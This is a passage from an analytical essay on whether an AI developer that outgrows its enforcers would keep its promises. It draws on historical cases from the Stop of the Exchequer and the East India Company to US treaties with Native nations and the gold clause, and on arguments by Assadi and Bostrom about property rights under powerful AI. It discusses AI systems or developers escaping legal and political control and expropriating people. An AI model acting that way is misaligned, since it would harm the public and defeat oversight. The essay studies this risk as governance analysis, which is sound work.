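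Sanctions may have been rare because the threat of them was enough, so their rarity does not settle whether they mattered. Tomz's evidence from the handbooks is harder to dismiss, since investors who relied on gunboats would presumably have wanted to read about them. But he and his opponents study different places and periods. Force was a realistic option against a small Caribbean country before the First World War, and much less so against a large state in the 1930s.

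Both kinds of pressure require the creditors, or someone acting for them, to be stronger than the debtor in some respect. Nobody sent gunboats to collect from a great power. A developer with decisive capability would by definition be too strong for either kind of pressure, so only concern for its reputation would be left to make it keep its commitments.

### What changed in England after 1688

In January 1672 Charles II of England was preparing for war with the Dutch and had run out of money. He suspended repayment of more than £1 million he had borrowed, mostly from London bankers, in what became known as the Stop of the Exchequer. He later replaced the lenders' short-term notes with long-term claims, but much of the interest was still unpaid in 1688, when Parliament's supporters drove out his brother, James II.

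Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that Charles suspended loans made on his own authority but not those authorised by Parliament, which controlled his taxes. He was equally short of money in both cases.

After 1688 Parliament extended this protection to nearly all government debt. North and Weingast describe several changes that made the new king, William III, a safer borrower. Loan terms could not change without the consent of Parliament, where wealthy lenders were well represented. Each new long-term loan came with a tax set aside to pay the interest. The king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying the Bank, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so a default would also have cut off the government's next loan.

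The government could soon borrow far more, and more cheaply, according to the figures that North and Weingast collected:

| Period | Government debt | Cost of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | About £1 million | 6–30%, for small short-term loans only |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million (1695) | 14% on the first long-term loan (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million (1720) | 5% (1721) |
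| 1730–31 | £51.4 million (1730) | 3% (1731) |

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, doubt that the new institutions deserve the credit. They studied British borrowing from 1690 to 1790 and found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution of 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well.

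Cox replies that interest rates are only part of the evidence. A lender who distrusts a king may charge him more, but a higher rate makes default more tempting, so the lender's main response is to lend less for a shorter time, or not at all. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. The interest rate on that debt also fell from about 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699. This is good evidence that lenders came to trust the government within a few years, though the war with France also gave the government a reason to borrow that earlier kings had lacked. Sussman and Yafeh's finding still counts against expecting a new safeguard to earn full confidence quickly. A developer that might outgrow its enforcers within a few years cannot wait decades for that confidence, as England did until the 1730s.

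### Short leashes and standing armies

Cox also has a different explanation of why the settlement worked. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. To measure the difference, Cox calculates how much of a monarch's income Parliament could threaten to cut off:

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

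Here T is the yearly revenue that will lapse in *n* years unless Parliament renews it, P is the permanent revenue and *r* is the discount rate. At a 10 percent discount rate, the result is 7 percent for James and 69 percent for William.

The same formula applies to a company. If half of a developer's revenue came from government contracts due for renewal in a year, the government's hold would be about 45 percent. If the contracts had eight years left, it would be only 23 percent. Frequent renewal keeps the promiser dependent, provided that the other side can refuse to renew without serious harm to itself. Parliament often could not, since cutting off money during a war might have lost it. It eventually found a less risky punishment, forcing out the ministers who had given the king bad advice.

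William accepted these limits because he wanted money to fight France. He refused to give Parliament a veto over new long-term debt until 1693, when he was desperate for funds. The Crown was also militarily weak. North and Weingast think the revolt against the Stuart kings would probably have failed if England had had a standing army, because the king would have commanded it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then forbade the king to keep one in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A developer with decisive capability would resemble a king who had an army and an independent income.

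Such a developer might still have reason to honor its obligations to insiders. Founders and staff own shares in today's AI companies, and a company that cheated its engineers could expect them to leave. Their position is a little like that of the lenders who sat in Parliament. But their leverage depends on the company needing their work, and the AI systems that made the developer so powerful would probably already be doing much of it.

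Insiders' power doesn't necessarily help outsiders, either. *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) notes that states had the best access to credit when their institutions gave creditors privileged access to decisions and limited the influence of the taxpayers who had to repay the debt. This made promises to lenders more credible, but at other people's expense. Similarly, a developer run by its shareholders might pay every dividend on time and pay the trust nothing.

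### The Soviet repudiation

In February 1918 the new Soviet government cancelled the debts of the Russian Empire, including all foreign loans. Among domestic lenders, people of modest means who held up to 10,000 rubles of state bonds were to receive certificates in a new loan, while banks and the rich got nothing.

Defaulting governments usually plead poverty. Russia was poor, but the Bolsheviks denied that they owed the money at all. They argued that the tsar had borrowed to oppress the people, who therefore had no duty to repay his bankers. The St Petersburg Soviet, a revolutionary workers' council, had warned lenders in December 1905 that the people would not repay loans the tsar took out while he was at war with them. French and other investors still lent him 2.25 billion francs the following April.

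This is a clear example of the type-shift problem. For decades the empire had carefully serviced its foreign debt so that it could keep borrowing. Its reputation was therefore a reasonable basis for predicting what the tsar's ministers would do, but not what Lenin would do.

The creditors found no punishment that worked. Britain, France, the United States and Japan sent troops to Russia in 1918, mostly because of the war against Germany and the civil war that followed, and the troops left without restoring the debts. At the Genoa conference in 1922, the Soviet delegation offered to discuss the old loans in return for new credit, and claimed compensation for the damage the intervention had done. The talks failed. Western governments were divided by then. Britain had signed a trade agreement with the Soviets in 1921, and Germany made its own peace with them during the conference.

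The Soviet Union still needed foreign machinery, and it generally paid for it on time. Suppliers learned that the new government would pay its own bills even though it would not pay the tsar's debts. A developer under new management could likewise honour this year's contracts for chips and electricity while dismissing a pledge to the public as its founders' naive idea, and its reputation with suppliers might hardly suffer.

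The creditors eventually got something. Moscow settled with Britain in 1986, and Russia agreed in 1996 to pay France $400 million, a tiny fraction of what French savers had lost. Both times, Moscow wanted to borrow again, and the old claims were an obstacle to raising money from investors in the creditor's country. By the first settlement nearly seventy years had passed, too late for most of the people who were owed.

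### A court finds Argentina's weak point

Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of bonds in December 2001. In 2005 and 2010, holders of about 93 percent of the bonds exchanged them for new ones worth far less. NML Capital, a fund belonging to the American investment firm Elliott Management, refused the exchange and sued for the full amount in New York, whose law governed the old bonds.

NML easily won judgments against Argentina but had trouble collecting on them. American law protects most property of foreign governments from seizure, and Argentina kept the rest where creditors could not seize it. In 2012 NML persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, the *Libertad*. An international tribunal ordered its release two months later because warships are immune from seizure.

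NML then relied on a clause in the old bonds in which Argentina promised to rank them at least equally with its other foreign debts. Judge Thomas Griesa held that Argentina had broken this promise by paying holders of the new bonds and refusing to pay holders of the old ones. In 2012 he ordered Argentina to pay NML and its fellow plaintiffs in full, about $1.3 billion, whenever it made a full payment on the new bonds. He also barred the banks and clearing houses that handled the payments from helping Argentina evade the order.

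Griesa could not make Argentina pay NML, but he could block its payments to the new bondholders. In June 2014, after the US Supreme Court had declined to hear the case, Argentina sent $539 million to the Bank of New York Mellon for those bondholders. The bank did not pass the money on, for fear of violating Griesa's order. By the end of July Argentina was in default again, this time on debts it was trying to pay. Its congress passed a law to route the payments through Buenos Aires instead, and Griesa held the country in contempt of court, with little visible effect.

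The deadlock lasted until Argentina elected a president, Mauricio Macri, who wanted to borrow abroad again. In February 2016 his government agreed to pay the four largest holdouts about $4.65 billion. In April it sold $16.5 billion of new bonds and used much of the money to settle with its old creditors.

The injunction alone did not make Argentina comply. It had been in force for well over a year before Macri took office, and his predecessor had preferred default to compliance. The court made holding out more damaging, and voters then elected a president who was unwilling to accept that damage. If Argentina had not wanted new loans, it might have gone on defying the judge indefinitely.

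A court would be in a stronger position against a developer than against Argentina, since a company has no sovereign immunity and the court can seize its bank accounts. Even if the developer grew too strong to confront directly, a judge might have authority over the banks that paid its dividends, and could order them not to pay shareholders until the trust was paid. That would work as long as the developer wanted to pay people through institutions that obeyed the court. It would fail if the developer could reward its insiders with computing power or robots instead of dollars, or if the banks feared losing the developer's services more than they feared the judge.

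### Debtors who still needed the world

Every government described here broke its promises while it was weak, or at least while it still wanted things that only outsiders could supply. Philip II had the world's richest silver mines but could not pay his soldiers without Genoese loans. The Soviet Union rejected capitalism and then bought tractors and machine tools from capitalist countries.

Sovereign debt is an imperfect guide to how a developer with decisive capability would behave. Philip's revenue had been below trend for several years before each default. When it recovered he settled, because he could pay more easily and expected to need his bankers in the next crisis. A developer would break its promises because it had become too powerful for anyone to enforce them. As it grew richer it would need its creditors less, so they would have no recovery to wait for, and no later crisis would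 make it settle.

The record is more useful for the years before that point. A developer that must still raise money, buy chips and keep its staff is in much the same position as these borrowers. One might expect it to behave as they did, paying when it can, bargaining when it can't, and looking after the creditors it needs most.

A few governments have depended less on their creditors than Philip or Argentina did. In 1933 the United States cancelled its promises to repay bonds in gold, and investors kept buying its debt.

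## Compare with powers that outgrew those they had promised

A developer with decisive capability is better compared with parties that gained bargaining power after making promises than with governments that defaulted on their lenders, because most of those governments were short of money.

### The East India Company outgrows its hosts

The English East India Company was a private firm with shareholders in London and a royal charter from 1600. For a century and a half it traded in India only because Indian rulers let it. In 1717 the Mughal emperor Farrukhsiyar allowed it to trade in Bengal free of customs duties for 3,000 rupees a year. The exemption covered only the Company's own goods, but while the Company was still weak, its employees were already using its passes for private trade, and Bengal's treasury lost duties the emperor had not waived.

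The balance of power changed in 1757. Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, had seized the Company's settlement at Calcutta the year before. Robert Clive recaptured it, and in February the two sides made peace. Within months Clive was plotting with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's generals, to overthrow Siraj and make Mir Jafar ruler. Admiral Charles Watson, who commanded the British fleet, thought it extraordinary to depose a man with whom they had just made a solemn treaty, according to one of Watson's officers.

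A Calcutta merchant called Omichund acted as a go-between. By Clive's account, he threatened to reveal the plot unless he received 3 million rupees and 5 percent of the ruler's treasure. Clive's side prepared two treaties, a real one on white paper that left Omichund out and a false one on red paper that included his reward. Watson refused to sign the false treaty, so someone else signed for him. Clive later told a parliamentary committee that he would have ordered the signing with or without Watson's consent. In June Clive won the battle of Plassey, Mir Jafar took the throne, and Omichund learned that he would get nothing.

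Omichund's only leverage over the Company was a secret that became worthless on the day of the battle. He needed to be paid before then, but he had accepted a promise of payment afterward. No court was likely to help him collect a reward for overthrowing a government. Parliament investigated Clive in 1773 but cleared him, and by then Omichund had been dead for six years. Clive meant to cheat him from the start, so this was fraud rather than a case of a promiser changing course after becoming stronger.

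The East India Company's promise to the Mughal emperor is a better example of a power outgrowing someone it had made a promise to. In 1765 the Company promised Shah Alam II 2.6 million rupees a year in exchange for the right to collect taxes in Bengal. According to Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, the Company now taxed 10 million people, twice the population of England. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company received more than £5 million a year and had an army of 50,000 men.

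The Company's payment to the emperor was only about a twentieth of this income. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the Company, still stopped it in the early 1770s, after a famine and a financial crisis. He argued that the emperor had put himself under the protection of the Marathas, a rival power. The emperor had no army that could collect the money, and the Company was paying for its own army partly with revenue from his grant.

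The Company escaped some other treaties by renegotiating them. In 1765 it dealt with the ruler of Oudh, a large state west of Bengal, as an independent sovereign. In 1768 it added a clause limiting how many troops he could keep, and a further treaty in 1773 included a subsidy, according to charges discussed in the House of Commons in 1806 and printed in Hansard. Oudh's subsidy paid for Company troops, and as Oudh came to rely on them it became less able to refuse the Company's next demand. By 1801 the Company had taken about half of Oudh's territory, and in 1856 it annexed the rest.

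### A treaty that the courts would not enforce

Muhammad Ali, the ruler of the Carnatic in south-eastern India, had borrowed heavily from the Company and its officials. In 1781 he assigned the Company his revenues for the duration of a war. The war ended in 1784, but the Company kept the assignment, and he sued it in London. *Empire in Equity* (Davis, 2022) recounts the lawsuit.

In 1791 Muhammad Ali's lawyers asked the Court of Chancery to make the Company account for what it had collected. They presented the case as an ordinary dispute between debtor and creditor. The Company replied that both sides were sovereign powers, so no English court could judge between them. Lord Chancellor Thurlow let the case continue because the Company's pleadings did not clearly establish that it was more than a body created by English law. In 1793, after Thurlow had left office, the court accepted the Company's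 argument and dismissed the claim, holding that the agreement was political rather than commercial. In 1801 the Company forced a treaty that gave it control of the whole Carnatic.

Clive had fared much better against the Company. Mir Jafar had granted him a large annual income from the rent the Company owed for land around Calcutta. The Company refused to keep paying, and Clive sued. By Davis's account, it agreed to pay him for ten more years because it feared a court defeat and a public relations disaster. It also wanted him to go back to Bengal. The Company thus kept paying an Englishman who had lawyers, allies among the shareholders and skills it needed, while an Indian ruler with a signed treaty got nothing.

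Davis concludes that courts do intervene in contests for empire, and that the question is when and for whom. In *Secretary of State in Council of India v Kamachee Boye Sahab* (1859), a case about another Indian ruler's property, Britain's highest colonial court explained that in dealings between states, ordinary courts lacked "the power of enforcing any decision which they may make".

A developer that had taken over part of a country's defence might make a similar argument about its own agreements. American courts already give government contractors a limited version of this protection. The trustees in the running example would then have to persuade a judge that their $10 billion claim was an ordinary debt.

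### How London regained control

The East India Company outgrew the rulers of India but not the British state. It needed Parliament to renew its charter, the navy to protect its ships, and the Bank of England to lend it money. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) compares the Company with SpaceX and argues that governments hesitate to restrain a national champion while they compete with a foreign rival. Britain was competing with France and the Netherlands, so it left the Company alone until a crisis forced the government to act.

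The first crisis was financial. After an inquiry in 1767, the Company agreed to pay Parliament £400,000 a year to settle the government's claim on Bengal's revenues. Within three years it could no longer pay. When banks failed across Europe in 1772, the Bank of England became reluctant to lend, and the Company had to ask for a rescue. The prime minister, Lord North, offered about £1.5 million on the condition that Parliament name a governor-general.

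Srivastava examined the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders and found that its directors, who had once treated their powers as privileges lent by the Crown, had come to describe them as rights that belonged to the Company. The directors threatened to refuse the rescue rather than accept Parliament's terms, but they needed the money, and North got much of what he wanted.

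Parliament then took 85 years to finish bringing the Company under its control. In 1783 a bill to put the Company under a government-appointed council failed in the House of Lords, and the ministry fell. Pitt's India Act of 1784 created commissioners to supervise the Company and forbade it to pursue conquests, but Hastings went on fighting wars. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of Indian trade in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. Many politicians had little desire to move faster. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that when the House of Commons once considered taking over the Company's territories, nearly a quarter of MPs held Company stock, and the proposal failed.

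A rebellion in 1857 ended the Company's rule, and the Crown took over its territories and army in 1858. Many of the rebel soldiers came from Oudh, which the Company had annexed in 1856 in breach of a treaty, so breaking that treaty helped to end its rule. Common Dreams reports that the historian William Dalrymple compares the Company with today's technology firms. He thinks the government feared that the Company's greed would lose Britain its most valuable colony.

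British control did little for the people to whom the Company had broken its promises. The Crown kept Bengal and Oudh. Queen Victoria did promise to honour the Company's treaties with the remaining Indian princes, and Britain, which had by then learned how dangerous annexation could be, largely stopped annexing their states.

### American treaties with Native nations

In 1831 Justice William Johnson of the US Supreme Court cited the Carnatic case as a reason not to hear the Cherokee Nation's complaint against the state of Georgia.

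The United States guaranteed the Cherokees their remaining land in a treaty of 1791. The country was then weak, with a tiny army, and feared that Britain or Spain would arm Native nations against it. By the late 1820s the Cherokees had no such allies, settlers greatly outnumbered them, and prospectors had found gold on their land. Georgia passed laws to abolish the Cherokee government and open the territory to settlement.

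The Court dismissed the first case because it did not consider the Cherokee Nation a foreign state. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), which a missionary had brought, it held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia kept the missionary in prison for another ten months, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokees. In 1835 federal officials found a small faction willing to sign a treaty giving up the homeland without the Cherokee government's authority. The Senate approved it by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. Georgia had openly breached the Cherokees' rights, but the treaty made taking their land lawful, at least on paper. In 1838 soldiers began driving out about 16,000 Cherokees, and perhaps 4,000 people died.

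Later treaties had stronger terms. At Medicine Lodge in 1867, the United States agreed that the Kiowas and Comanches would lose no more of their shared reservation unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners obtained an agreement to sell about 2 million acres for $2 million, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *American Constitutionalism*. The tribes almost immediately alleged fraud. The Interior Department later reported that too few men had signed, but Congress went ahead with the sale.

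The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued and lost. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the consent clause could not limit the authority of Congress, which could override a treaty by passing a law. Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90 percent between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). The clause's three-quarters rule was a good safeguard against a handful of unauthorised signatories, but it gave no protection against a promiser that could change the law and whose own judges made the final ruling.

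The Sioux had a similar clause in their treaty of 1868, which reserved the Black Hills for them. After an army expedition found gold there, Congress threatened to cut off their food rations, and in 1877 it took the land with the signatures of about a tenth of the adult men. The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a law allowing it in 1920, and Congress had to pass another in 1978 to reopen their case. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus simple interest of 5 percent a year.

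The total came to about $105 million. With compound interest, which a saver would normally have earned, it would have been about $2.6 billion. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) the Court went further for another nation. It ruled five to four that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma, which covers about 3 million acres and includes much of Tulsa, still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law. Congress had promised the land to the Creeks in the 1830s. The majority reasoned that although Congress had since broken many of its promises to them, it had never passed a law ending the reservation.

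A written right can therefore outlast a long period in which nobody enforces it. The Creeks regained a legal boundary and some authority over criminal cases, but not the private land inside that boundary, and the Court narrowed the practical effect in another case two years later. According to EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, the Court has never overturned its 1903 ruling, though later decisions have recognised some constitutional limits on Congress's power, particularly over property. These revivals depended on independent judges inside the stronger party's own government, and they came generations after the Cherokees removed in 1838 had died.

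### The gold clause

In 1918 the United States sold bonds to pay for the First World War and promised to repay buyers in gold coin "of the present standard of value", which protected them if the dollar lost value. In 1933, during the Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in their gold, and on 5 June Congress cancelled gold clauses in public and private contracts. In January 1934 Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35.

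John Perry held a $10,000 government bond payable in gold coin. At the new price, that coin would have been worth $16,931.25, and he sued for that sum. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not cancel the government's own promise, so refusing the gold was a breach. But the Court awarded Perry no money, because a breach entitles the victim only to what they have lost. If the Treasury had given him gold coins, the law would have stopped him from keeping, exporting or freely selling them. He could only have exchanged them for $10,000 in ordinary money, which the government had already offered him.

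The government had eliminated the damages by changing the conditions under which the court measured them. Four justices dissented, and McReynolds, in *Gold Clause Cases*, called the result a "repudiation of national obligations". Later in 1935 Congress withdrew its permission for further suits of this kind. Roosevelt had drafted a speech to give if he lost, explaining why he would not carry out the decision.

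The ruling is partly defensible. Prices were lower in 1935 than in 1918, when the government issued the bond, so Perry's $10,000 bought more food or clothing. The government also kept paying principal and interest in dollars. But Perry had bought a promise of gold, and the clause failed in the situation it was meant for. The government had always been able to change the law, so it broke the promise because it had acquired a strong reason to, not because it had become much stronger than its bondholders.

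A developer can't pass laws, but it might achieve a similar effect by controlling a market. Suppose it had promised the trust a fixed amount of computing power instead of money, and later became the only company that could run useful AI on the chips but refused to do so for the trustees. If it then failed to supply the computing power, a court might conclude that the trustees had lost very little.

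### Oil and the obsolescing bargain

Foreign oil companies were once much stronger than the countries in which they drilled. They had the money, the engineers and the tankers, and could go elsewhere if a government asked for too much. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how companies lose this advantage, a process he called the obsolescing bargain. Once a company has spent its money on wells and pipelines that it cannot take away, the government can demand new terms.

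Suppose a company spends $10 billion on wells that will earn $3 billion a year after running costs. It agrees to pay the government $1 billion a year and keep $2 billion. Before drilling, it would have refused any deal that left it less than, say, $1.5 billion a year. After drilling, it would be better off accepting even $100 million a year than leaving, because the wells are worth nothing anywhere else. The government can therefore raise its share to almost the full $3 billion.

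Governments usually began by asking for a bigger share. Venezuela obtained an equal split of profits in the 1940s, and by 1952 most producing countries had one, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *International Petroleum Agreements-1*. Iran went further and nationalised its industry in 1951. The big companies still controlled the market and organised an embargo, and in 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister. Iran kept formal ownership of its oil, but foreign companies returned under a new agreement. Mexico had fared better after seizing its oil in 1938. It kept the industry and eventually paid the American companies the market value of their assets, under a settlement that Washington imposed in 1941.

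By the 1970s, oil-producing countries had their own engineers and more buyers to choose from, and many took over their oil industries. Vivoda (2008) quotes Vernon's explanation that rival sources of capital, technology and markets weaken any single company's bargaining position. Ostrowski (2023), in *The Twilight of Resource Nationalism*, warns against explaining every quarrel between a state and an extractive company this way. High oil prices also gave governments an incentive to take over, whether or not their bargaining power had changed.

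Companies have learned to delay some of what they bring to a host country. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022) find in *I'll pay you later* that in oil-rich countries with weak institutions, the major companies' contracts delay investment, production and tax payments. If the company in the example had spent only $2 billion so far and planned to spend the other $8 billion over the next decade, the government would lose much more by driving it out.

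An AI developer could be on either side of such a bargain. When it builds a data centre, it is in the oil company's position, because the host government can raise taxes once the building is up. The developer's investors are in the same position towards the developer. Once they have paid for the chips and training, they cannot take their money back, and they have little to bargain with unless the developer needs more money.

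### The cases compared

Several of the promises failed in more than one way. The table lists each under the form that did the most damage.

| Form of failure | Promise | What moved the balance | Who could object | What ended or limited the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open breach | Company's reward for Omichund | Victory at Plassey | Omichund, with no court to turn to | Nothing |
| Open breach | Company's yearly payment to the emperor | Bengal's taxes and the army they paid for | The emperor, without an army | Nothing |
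| Open breach, no damages | US bonds payable in gold | Depression; control of private gold | Bondholders, in court | The government still paid in dollars |
| Lawful escape | Company's treaties with Oudh | Oudh's growing reliance on Company troops | Oudh's ruler; critics in Parliament | Rebellion of 1857, too late for Oudh |
| Lawful escape | Cherokee land guarantee | Settlement; loss of European allies | Cherokees, in court | Nothing before removal |
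| Lawful escape | Kiowa and Sioux consent clauses | Military defeat; dependence on rations | Both, though the Sioux needed Congress's permission to sue | Money, decades later |
| Lawful escape | Oil concessions | Sunk investment; rival buyers and engineers | Companies and their home governments | Embargoes; compensation; need for new investment |
| Hollowing out | Company's duty-free trade in Bengal | None needed | Bengal's rulers | Nothing lasting |

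Lawful escape is the most common form in the table, even though most of these powers could have broken their promises openly. The United States kept collecting signatures from Native nations long after it could have taken their land without asking. Legal form helped officials persuade their own courts, legislators and voters. People relying on a developer should therefore not expect it to announce clearly that it no longer intends to keep its word.

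### What a developer would have in common with them

The East India Company is the closest match because it was a private firm that knew far more about its business than its overseers did. A letter took about five months to reach India from London, so the government might not learn of a war until after it had begun. A developer's managers might similarly know about a new system months before any official. Some politicians would probably own the developer's shares, as MPs owned the Company's.

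The main difference is that the Company was always subject to the British government. By 1800 it had a larger military force than England's, but it never used that force against the government. Its directors, its shareholders and most of their property were in Britain, where the police and the courts could reach them. A developer with decisive capability would not be subject to a similar authority, though one that had outgrown its customers and its home state but still needed another country's chips might be.

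The public would be in much the same position as the Native nations were, since it has no vote inside the institution that made the promise. It might be worse off in one respect, because a company has no judges of its own. The Sioux and the Creeks eventually persuaded judges whom the United States had appointed but could not dismiss. A company's nearest equivalent is a nonprofit board or a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose powers the stockholders may be able to change.

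Prejudice also made these promises easier to break. Muhammad Ali's lawyers had to answer the objection that he was not a Christian, and many American officials regarded Native people as obstacles to civilisation. A developer's leaders would have less reason to despise the people they owed, many of whom would be their neighbours and customers. It is hard to judge how much this would protect those people, since the gold clause did not protect citizens from their own government.

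### Kept promises are easier to forget

Few people would know Omichund's name if Clive had paid him instead of cheating him. Suppose powerful parties made 1,000 promises and broke 100. If people remember half of the broken promises but only one in 50 of the kept ones, they will remember 50 broken promises and 18 kept ones, and will think that powerful parties break their word about three-quarters of the time.

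The cases here have the same bias, so they are evidence of how promises fail after a shift in power, but not of how often. Less famous records include some promises that held. Chan Robles' *Indian Treaties* lists two Supreme Court cases from 1867 that stopped Kansas and New York from taxing tribal land, though the Court was restraining states rather than Congress. Large datasets correct the bias better because they include forgotten contracts. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, for instance, uses fiscal data on 2,468 oil agreements. Such a dataset could still miss promises that became worthless without a recorded breach, and it cannot include deals that were never signed because the weaker side expected to be cheated.

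The Panama Canal is a case in which a strong party kept a promise to give up something valuable. A 1903 treaty had given the United States control of the canal and the land around it forever. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter agreed to hand both over by the end of 1999. Many Americans were furious, and the Senate approved the two treaties by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than they needed to pass.

The United States then became much stronger. In December 1989 American troops invaded Panama, overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega, and destroyed its army. The Soviet Union, America's only serious rival, collapsed in 1991. After that, no court or foreign power could have made the United States give up the canal, but it handed the canal to Panama on 31 December 1999.

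Handing over the Panama Canal as promised was less of a sacrifice for the United States than it might have been. The largest American warships no longer fitted through the canal, saboteurs could easily have closed it, and the United States kept the right to defend the canal's neutrality. Breaking the promise would also have angered the rest of Latin America. The gradual handover probably made the promise harder to break as well. Panama took over most of the surrounding zone in 1979, Panamanians came to fill the canal's jobs, and from 1990 a Panamanian ran it. By 1999 an American president who wanted to keep the canal would have had to replace much of its staff as well as break a treaty.

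Whether the United States keeps its promise still depends on who is in charge in Washington. In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Trump said the United States was taking the Panama Canal back.

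## Test the case that property rights would survive anyway

The United States gave up the Panama Canal in 1999, although nobody could have forced it to. Several writers expect property rights to survive very powerful AI for a similar reason. They argue that even the strongest party might lose something by ignoring those rights. Most are writing about AI systems that could rob humanity, but much of their reasoning also applies to a company that could cheat its investors or refuse to pay a trust.

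### Fear of being next

Alaska's wealth, not counting federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), thinks the other states hold back mainly because seizing everything in Alaska would destroy trust in property everywhere. People in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to be robbed stop working and investing, so even the states that took Alaska's wealth would soon find little to buy.

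Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed and Lenin retreated from the policy, though a world war and a civil war were also ruining Russia at the time. In Assadi's view, people respect property because everyone else does, not because they like the owner or need the owner's work. Assadi therefore expects property rights to protect even people who have no useful labour left to sell and live entirely on their investments.

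The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also argues that AI-run firms could build their own economy in the desert but would grow faster by leasing factories and buying power from humans, and that firms that did so would outcompete any that cut themselves off. He compares AIs to well-paid American workers, who hand over roughly 20 percent of their income to elderly strangers. Few would give that much voluntarily, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. Many might leave if the tax rate were 99 percent.

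Both arguments hold only if several parties have similar strength. Assadi accepts that an AI able to defeat everyone by itself would have no reason to preserve the existing economy, since nobody else's reaction would matter to it. A developer with decisive capability would be in the same position. Patel's taxpayers pay partly because the tax office is stronger than they are. A commenter on his essay adds that groups that lost economic power have rarely kept political power, and that governments can control a company like Apple partly because the economy still runs on human labour.

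Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which could produce a single dominant AI, at only 5 to 10 percent, mainly because AI would have to improve itself with a fixed stock of chips and data it generated itself. He also expected AI to enter the economy gradually because its abilities were so uneven. In January 2026 he cited its trouble with online shopping as an example, but by December, according to Fortune, OpenAI was selling personal agents that make purchases for their users. His argument about chips still stands, but a company might become dominant without such an explosion, for example by making a government depend on it.

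A second difficulty, even among equals, is that taking one group's property frightens only people who resemble the victims. Georgia took the Cherokees' land without making white farmers afraid for their own. Assadi replies that removal was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other Native nations then had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars with them grew worse. But citizens went on buying and selling land with confidence. Assadi also considers whether AIs might agree to protect only one another's property, and thinks this most likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly.

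A group of powerful developers could similarly distinguish shares from pledges, so the fear of being expropriated next protects investors better than it protects the public. If the developer in the running example confiscated the outside investors' 30 percent, every other shareholder, including its own engineers, would have reason to worry. If it stopped paying the trust, those shareholders could tell themselves that it had broken a charitable promise but had not taken anyone's property.

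### Giving powerful people a stake

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to make property rights in AI harder to attack by spreading them widely. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Rival states could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent each. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes.

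Bostrom gives two reasons to expect such an arrangement to hold. Property and company law are old, familiar and tied into the rest of society, so they may be sturdier than an institution invented for AGI. And if politicians and wealthy families in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose any seizure.

Bostrom worries about a government seizing the company. Defence contractors have largely avoided this by lobbying and by spreading factories across important political districts. Bostrom thinks AI companies may be more exposed, since they could make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame them for mass unemployment. He suggests that they hold some intellectual property through overseas companies and place data centres in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything.

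Someone relying on a developer's promise has the opposite worry, that the company's assets will be too hard to reach. Bostrom would let the host government regulate the company and even halt its work, but whatever protects the company's assets from seizure by the government also protects them from a court collecting a debt. If the developer in the running example had moved its most valuable software to a holding company abroad, the trustees would have to pursue it there.

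Powerful shareholders would do more to protect other shareholders than to protect the trust. Managers who cheated investors would make enemies of ministers and pension funds as well as ordinary savers. They would have much less reason to fear a backlash for cheating the trust, because every shareholder would gain from the trust's loss. Similarly, MPs who owned East India Company stock had a reason to protect the Company, but not the Indian rulers it had made promises to.

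Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, so ownership is already becoming more widespread, as Bostrom wants. But the founders kept a majority of the votes on general matters, so buying shares doesn't spread control in the same way. Bostrom accepts that some shares could carry more votes than others, but would like both profits and votes to be widely held.

Bostrom also limits the model to the period between now and full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes. Wide ownership might let the world reach that point with less conflict and more people holding a claim. He does not argue that a company too strong for any government would then have to honour those claims.

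### Would the staff refuse?

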